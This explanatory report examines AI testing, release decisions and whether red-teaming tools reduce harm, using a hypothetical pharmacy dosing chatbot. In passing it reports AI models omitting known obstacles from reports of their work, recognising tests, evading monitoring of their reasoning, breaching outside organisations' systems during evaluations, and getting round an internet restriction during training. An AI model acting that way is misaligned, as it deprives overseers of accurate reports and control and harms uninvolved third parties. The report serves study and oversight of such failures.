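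*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. The model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but the original news report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The newspaper calls OpenAI's decision not to release the model a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds.

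This shows that internal test results can lead a company to stop a release, which had not happened in any of the six cases that Feffer and colleagues examined. OpenAI had tests for these behaviours and a standard to compare the results with, whereas in 2025 it had no test for sycophancy. But a decision to stop a launch is much easier to defend in a meeting with a bad score than with a tester's feeling that something is wrong, so this case does not show that OpenAI would now act on such a feeling alone. The company was also under heavy scrutiny after its models had broken into outside systems that summer, and outsiders can't separate the effect of the tests from that of the pressure.

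Seven weeks later OpenAI released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as intended for complex professional work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, has a section on "blocker deception", which means leaving out obstacles when reporting on a task. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes the card as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, Sol, did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but were more likely to omit known obstacles. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

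OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, then released GPT-6.2, which reported some things less fully than the model already on sale. These decisions may be consistent, because GPT-6.2's omissions may be milder and OpenAI had added a safeguard. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that OpenAI was investigating the cause of the omissions and had built a central system, Control Room, that watches the models' tasks and can stop them. But without GPT-6.1's scores and the standard it failed, a reader can't tell whether GPT-6.2 was better or OpenAI had relaxed the standard. A company can prevent this doubt by publishing its standard before the results come in.

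### Harm caused by testing

Testing can also cause harm. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its models had breached the systems of three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations. The organisations had not agreed to take part. A team that tests an agent therefore has to assess the risks of the test as well as those of the product. It should confirm that the agent can't reach anyone outside the test, and have someone monitor the run with the power to stop it.

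Stopping a training run can take longer than detecting a problem with it. Mint reported that when an OpenAI research model got round a restriction on internet access during training on 20 September 2026, the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours.

### What the rules ask

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout a system's life. They must identify known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimate them for both proper use and foreseeable misuse. They must also take account of what they learn after release, and adopt measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. Testing is only one part of this process. Providers must test before release against metrics and thresholds they have already set, so a company that runs a scanner before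 deciding what score is good enough doesn't meet this requirement.

Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and a signed test report does not meet this requirement. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system.

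Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. A classifier that sorts airline complaints would probably not count as high-risk, but the medicines chatbot might if regulators classed it as a medical device.

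In 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, voluntary guidance that lists 12 risks and about 200 suggested actions. It warns that tests before release may not match the conditions of use, and says companies should analyse red-teaming results further before basing decisions on them. It also suggests deciding in advance what would justify switching a system off.

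Long lists can encourage box-ticking too. Jarmul says that frameworks such as these overwhelm organisations with hundreds of risks and remedies. She recommends bringing together people from departments such as security, privacy, product and finance to work out which threats are real for their own product. Rules can also be too vague. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, mentioned red teaming eight times but did not specify who should do it or what should happen to the findings. Feffer and colleagues found that when NIST asked for comments, even companies with experience of red teaming wanted more concrete guidance.

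### What a tool's report can count as evidence for

A tool's report is good evidence that a particular failure exists, because anyone can rerun the test and see it. It can show that a new version does worse than the old one on the same tests. OpenAI apparently judged GPT-6.1 Astra this way. The report can also support an estimate of how often a failure happens, if the team sampled the tests from real use and checked the grader. It can also show a regulator which tests the team ran, and when.

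The report can't show that the team chose the right things to test, that a search found everything, that the remaining risk is worth taking, or that the pharmacist on duty has the time and authority to overrule the chatbot. Someone in the release meeting needs to ask for other evidence on any of these points, such as complaints from a trial, a review by patients or a rehearsal of an emergency.

OpenAI reached a similar view of its own testing in December 2026. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) summarises an OpenAI post about fixed tests, monitoring during use, and adversarial audits, in which AI agents try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI considers the three together more convincing than any one of them.

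### A release procedure

Suppose a pharmacy chain wants to release the medicines chatbot and expects 2,000 questions a day about children's doses. Before testing, the team writes down which version it will test, which safeguards that version already has, and which results would be unacceptable. Feffer and colleagues include these points in a list of questions for red teams. They also ask who is responsible for each fix and how the team will check that it worked.

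**Who signs.** Balayn's participants disagreed about who was responsible for harm. Some named the developers, others the managers, the people who had requested the model, or an ethics committee. The chain should settle who is responsible before anyone sees a result. The chief pharmacist signs for the medical content and can refuse. An executive who will have to answer to customers and regulators signs for the release as a whole, and that person's bonus should not depend on the launch date. The developers confirm that the report is accurate and complete. If another company built the chatbot, that company signs for the product and the chain signs for its own use of it. Anyone who objects does so in writing, and the signatories reply in writing.

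A single dose above a child's maximum blocks the release until the team has found and fixed the cause and run a new search. A grader that nobody has checked against human labels also blocks it. If a tester feels that something is wrong but can't say what, the team delays the release for a fixed period, perhaps a week, while testers try to turn the feeling into tests. If they find nothing, the executive decides whether to release and records the reason.

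Some findings should restrict a release instead of blocking it. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes this approach for GPT-6 Astra, which is skilled enough at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company requires stronger safeguards. For GPT-6.2, OpenAI tightened the default limits on help with cybersecurity, and admitted that this would also hinder some legitimate research. The pharmacy chain can similarly restrict uses it has not tested. For example, if nobody has tested the chatbot on photographs of medicine labels, it should not accept photographs.

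Even if the chatbot gave 3,000 correct doses in random tests, its error rate could still be one in 1,000, or two wrong doses a day at 2,000 questions a day. The chain could therefore start with 200 questions a day and have a pharmacist check every dose before the parent sees it, preferably by working out the dose before looking at the chatbot's answer. After 150 days, the pharmacists would have checked 30,000 replies. If all were correct, the highest plausible error rate would fall to one in 10,000, which could still mean a wrong dose every five days at full use. The signatories would then have to decide whether to accept that risk, keep the pharmacist's check, or leave children's doses out of the product.

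To monitor the tool, the team has a pharmacist grade a random sample of conversations every week. The team also reads complaints and looks for kinds of question that were missing from the tests. It retests after every change to the prompt, the filter or the underlying model, because even a small change can cause problems, as the GPT-4o update did although it was supposed to be fairly subtle.

If a wrong dose reaches a parent, the person on duty immediately switches off answers about doses, without asking anyone, and a pharmacist contacts the parent. Switching those answers back on requires the same two signatures as the original release. If the weekly sample shows that a milder failure has risen above its limit, the team restores the previous version. It has to keep that version ready and practise switching back, since even OpenAI took about a day to do so. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI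 risk* treats incident response and disclosure as part of managing a model, and the chain should likewise decide beforehand whom it will tell and how quickly.

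## Whether the tools reduce harm in use

The pharmacy chain's release procedure would take up pharmacists' time and add months of delay, so the chain can reasonably ask whether it will mean fewer children get a wrong dose. Researchers have mostly studied easier questions. They can count the failures a tool finds, the failures a team fixes, the changes in how developers work, or the people the finished product harms. Each count is closer to measuring harm than the one before, but none of the studies below includes a count of people harmed.

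| What researchers measured | What they could not tell from it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| More failures found | Whether anyone fixed them | Several controlled experiments |
| Failures fixed | Whether customers would ever have met them | A few experiments, and reports from companies |
| Development practice changed | Whether the product became safer | Interviews, surveys and small pilots |
| Fewer people harmed | | None in these studies |

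### More failures found

AdaTest's users found five to ten times as many failures per minute as people using the older methods. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain for a newer kind of product, a shopping chatbot. Its 71 testers tried to make the chatbot misbehave, both without help and with three AI agents. One agent suggested attacks, one flagged possible failures in the replies, and one drafted the report, while the tester decided what to try and what to submit. With the agents, the attacks' average success rate rose from 4.0% to 14.2%.

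Testers often accepted the flags and draft reports with little change. They may have been right to, but a wrong flag that nobody checks goes into the report as a failure. The suggestions gave individual testers a wider range of attacks but sometimes narrowed what they tried next. Park and colleagues compared using all the agents together with using none, so the headline figures can't show which agent made the difference.

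The researchers then showed the results to four responsible AI practitioners, who wanted to know whether they could repeat a successful attack after fixing the product and what the testers had covered. They could not learn either from a success rate. The rate also gives little indication of how often ordinary shoppers would encounter these failures.

Ordinary users may find failures closer to daily life. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 45 users spend three weeks looking for harmful output from Stable Diffusion, which makes pictures from written descriptions. The WeAudit software can show the pictures for two prompts side by side, since a small change of wording can expose a stereotype. One worked example compares "A politician giving a speech" with "A politician's secretary giving a speech". Users then answer questions in the software about what they saw, why it could be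 harmful and to whom, and what the pictures would look like if the problem were fixed.

Afterwards, ten practitioners who build generative AI reviewed the system and the users' reports. They found the reports useful and could imagine using WeAudit in their own work, but this doesn't show that anyone changed a model. Park and colleagues point out that the WeAudit researchers evaluated their system as a whole, so it is hard to tell which features helped. The results for pictures also may not apply to text, where harm can come from a missing warning.

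### Failures fixed

Fewer studies follow a failure through to its repair. AdaTest's repairs held up better than the alternatives, and Anthropic's agents raised scores on ten kinds of failure, but in both cases the researchers judged the repairs by further tests. Ribeiro and Lundberg also describe a team's trial of AdaTest on a product already in use.

The team ran a classifier that matches text with videos from a database. The model had already gone through several external red-teaming reviews, but in one short session with AdaTest, without the researchers' help, the team found a gender bias it hadn't known about, along with related problems. The team fed these into its own repair process and later set out to build similar test collections for all its production models.

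This case is encouraging because the bias was in a live product and several reviews had missed it. But Ribeiro and Lundberg, who made AdaTest, don't say how many failures the team found, whether the repairs worked, or whether the bias had affected any user. A fresh tester might also have found the bias without AdaTest, since two people who test the same product tend to find different problems. The team could have checked this by giving a second tester the same amount of time without the tool.

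### Whether developers work differently

A tool can also reduce harm by changing a team's habits, for example by getting it to retest after every repair. *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examined how people had evaluated tools with such aims. These tools include workshop guides and documentation templates as well as software.

The researchers searched for tools in the last three months of 2022, using earlier reviews and the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery. They found 243 and removed 98, including 35 bare mathematical methods, 17 general statements of principle, and seven tools that were obsolete, missing or available only under a commercial licence. They chose 27 of the remaining 145 to cover different types, makers and stages of development; ten were software toolkits. They then analysed 37 publications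 about these 27 tools.

Berman and colleagues distinguish usability, or how easily people can use a tool, from effectiveness, or how far its use causes the intended change in a particular setting. They found that most evaluations focused on usability, though they gave no exact number. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, and they offered little evidence of it. Two studied the "initial effectiveness" of workshop guides, one in a classroom and the other in a series of pilot workshops. Another claimed that a workshop guide's effectiveness gave it an impact on society. The fourth acknowledged that measures based on users capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

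In many of the evaluations, each participant worked alone with a tool and a well-known public dataset. The researchers often recruited participants through their own contacts. In one study, participants played a team's decision-maker and reviewed an analysis that a colleague had supposedly prepared, but they didn't have to persuade a real manager to pay for more testing.

Berman and colleagues chose the 37 tools for variety, so four out of 37 isn't a rate for the whole field. They read only public documents in English, and companies may have better evidence that they haven't published. They also excluded a program for debugging training data because its makers didn't present it as addressing ethical issues. Their search ended before Microsoft released PyRIT or Anthropic released Petri, so the finding is weaker evidence about tools for chatbots and agents.

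For *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) collected 390 tools for auditing AI, including documents, and interviewed 35 practitioners. More than 180 of the tools help people set or manage standards, and more than 110 help them analyse a model's performance. Fewer than 50 help people discover harms, fewer than 15 help them campaign for a remedy, and two help auditors communicate their results. One auditor said that designing "the consequences and penalties" should matter as much as designing the audit.

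A shortage of tools may help explain why evidence about harm is scarce. It doesn't prove that teams ignore the people their products affect, since a team can read complaints without special software. Public databases of AI incidents provide some evidence, but Ojewale and colleagues note that these mostly record harm after it has happened, often from second-hand reports, and may not examine its causes in depth.

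Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners between April and November 2025 (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Of the practitioners surveyed, 86 had a system in production or a pilot, and 31 of those answered a question about how they evaluated their agents. Among these 31, 74% used human checking, 52% used a model as a grader and 42% used rules. Respondents could choose several methods, so the percentages don't show which one they relied on most.

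Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no curated set of tests with expected outputs, the kind that AdaTest's users build as they work. They used A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring of the live product instead. For some products, failures take a long time to notice. The developers of one insurance agent learned of its mistakes only through later consequences, such as financial losses or delays in approving patients' care.

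Many teams also limited what their agents could do. Some agents could read data but not change it, and about two-thirds of the agents in the survey took no more than ten steps before a person intervened. These limits make it harder to tell whether a testing tool reduced harm. If a team adopts the tool and makes its agent read-only in the same month, either change could explain a drop in complaints.

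Pan and colleagues caution against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They recruited many participants through their own networks and events, and relied on the teams' descriptions of their own work. The study didn't compare harm between teams that had test sets and teams that didn't. Such a comparison could mislead anyway, because teams with dangerous products may be the most likely to build test sets.

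### The case for an effect

Even without a trial, there is a good argument that some of this testing prevents harm. Berman and colleagues recommend that evaluators write down a "theory of change", the chain of steps by which a tool is supposed to achieve its goal, and then test each step. For the medicines chatbot, the chain might run as follows:

1. A tester uses the tool to find a question that gets a dangerous dose.
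2. Nobody would have found that fault without the tool.
3. The team repairs the fault, and the repair holds in use.
4. Some parent would otherwise have asked the question and followed the answer.

If all four steps hold, the tool has prevented a child from receiving a dangerous dose. Each step is plausible, so testing tools have probably prevented some harm, but it is harder to determine how much.

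Suppose the faults that only the tool can find would have caused 40% of the product's total harm. The team tries to repair enough of them to remove 80% of that harm, and 90% of the repair work succeeds. But the repairs also introduce new faults, which add 4% of the original total. The net reduction is then

0.40 × 0.80 × 0.90 − 0.04 = 0.248,

or about a quarter. Now suppose the tool mostly finds odd cases that customers rarely meet, which would have caused only 4% of the harm. With the other figures unchanged, the result is about −0.01, so the product becomes slightly more dangerous. Two teams could report the same number of failures found and fixed, yet one could prevent a quarter of the harm while the other prevented none.

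Software security gives some reason to think that debugging tools can reduce harm. Programmers use fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of strange inputs until one makes it crash. The crash can lead them to a flaw that an attacker could have exploited, which they can then patch. Most people would accept that such patches prevent some break-ins.

But the comparison with language models is imperfect. Everyone can agree that a program has crashed, and a programmer can often trace which parts of it depend on the patched lines. It is rarely as clear whether a model's reply is harmful or what else retraining has changed. Counting the flaws that a fuzzer finds also does not show that fuzzing reduces harm. Someone would have to compare break-ins with and without fuzzing, and attackers may move on to the flaws that remain.

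Tests can also prevent harm by keeping a product off the market, as OpenAI's apparently did with GPT-6.1 Astra. But the people waiting for it presumably went on using other models, which also fail, so the benefit is the difference between the harm Astra would have caused them and the harm the other models did.

### Why the benefit remains uncertain

A tool that sometimes catches a dangerous dose may still not make the product much safer. The evidence that tools help find failures comes from controlled comparisons, but reports from companies usually lack a comparison group. The video-matching team improved its tests, but it might have done so without the tool. New models also arrive every few months, so a product can become safer while a team is using a tool even if the tool contributed nothing.

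Much of the evidence also comes from people who built the tools. It may still be accurate, and Ribeiro and Lundberg published several limits of their own work. But toolmakers choose which cases to describe, and they have little reason to publish one in which a team used the tool for a month and found nothing new. Independent researchers could correct for this only if companies also let them see the unsuccessful cases.

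Finally, if a tool does take attention away from other checks, a team would not see the loss in its test results. Complaints might reveal it later, if customers noticed that something had gone wrong and reported it.

The tools may still be useful despite these doubts. They are most likely to help with failures that many users would encounter and that a team can check after a repair, such as giving the wrong dose for a common painkiller. The benefit is less certain for failures that depend on a user's circumstances, such as encouraging someone to leave a job, because a tester may not recognise them as failures. These studies don't provide the evidence needed to claim that a tool reduces harm by a particular percentage.

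### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could get that evidence by recruiting teams that run similar chatbots and randomly assigning half of them to receive a testing tool and training. The other teams would keep their usual methods but receive the same number of extra paid hours for testing, so that the extra time could not explain any difference in results. The researchers would then count confirmed reports of harm per 100,000 conversations.

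Suppose the usual rate is 20 reports per 100,000 conversations, and the tool lowers it to 15, about the reduction in the first example above. The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 allows a 5% chance of a false alarm if the tool makes no difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With rates of 0.00020 and 0.00015, each group needs about 1.1 million conversations. At 2,000 questions a day, the pharmacy chain would take 550 days to supply one group.

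Even that is too few, because the formula treats every conversation as independent. The researchers assign whole teams, and some teams have more dangerous products or more careful developers to begin with. For a trial that assigns teams, a standard formula is

teams per group ≈ 1 + (1.96 + 0.84)² × [(r₁ + r₂)/m + k²(r₁² + r₂²)] / (r₁ − r₂)².

Here r₁ and r₂ are the rates per 100,000 conversations, m is the number of conversations per team in hundreds of thousands, and k measures how much teams differ (the standard deviation of their underlying rates divided by the average). If k is 0.5 and each team supplies 100,000 conversations, each group needs about 61 teams and 6.1 million conversations. Observing each team for longer doesn't help much, because each group would still need about 50 teams even if every team supplied unlimited conversations.

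The researchers could reduce these numbers by measuring each team's harm rate for a few months before the trial, pairing teams with similar rates, and giving the tool to one team in each pair at random. The other teams could have it when the trial ended, which might persuade more companies to join.

Counting harm would be the hardest part. A parent who never learns that a dose was wrong can't report it. If such cases are equally likely to go unreported in both groups, the comparison is still fair. But a team with a new testing tool may also get better at noticing complaints, so its reports could rise while harm falls. To avoid this, the researchers should put the same reporting button in every product and collect the reports themselves. In an early study for WeAudit, all 11 users struggled to explain what was harmful about a picture even when they sensed something was wrong. The reporting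 form should therefore ask specific questions, as WeAudit's does. Pharmacists who don't know which group a chatbot belongs to could then decide which reports describe real harm and how severe it was.

Berman and colleagues suggest that the people a system affects should help decide what counts as effective. For the medicines chatbot, that would mean asking parents and carers before the trial which outcomes matter to them. They may care about an unnecessary night in hospital as well as a wrong dose. The researchers should register these outcomes publicly before they see any data, and someone other than the toolmaker should analyse the results.

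Berman and colleagues also warn that experiments of this kind usually assume a fixed treatment, while toolmakers keep changing their software. Researchers could freeze one version, but it might be out of date by the end of the trial. Letting teams update the tool as usual and recording the changes would probably be more useful. The result would then apply to the tool with its updates, which is what a company buys.

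The researchers should also record how many failures each team found and fixed. If harm didn't fall, they could then see whether the teams had found nothing new, had left failures unfixed, or had fixed failures that customers never encountered.

A company with enough customers could run a smaller version on its own. Two of its teams would each repair a copy of the same chatbot, one with the tool and one without, and both copies would have to meet the company's standard for release. The company would then send each new conversation to one copy at random. Differences between products would no longer matter, so about 1.1 million conversations per copy would be enough to detect the fall from 20 to 15. The result would cover only those two teams, and a difference between the copies might reflect the teams' skill rather than the tool. The company could repeat the comparison with other pairs of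 teams, or have the two teams swap methods for the next version.
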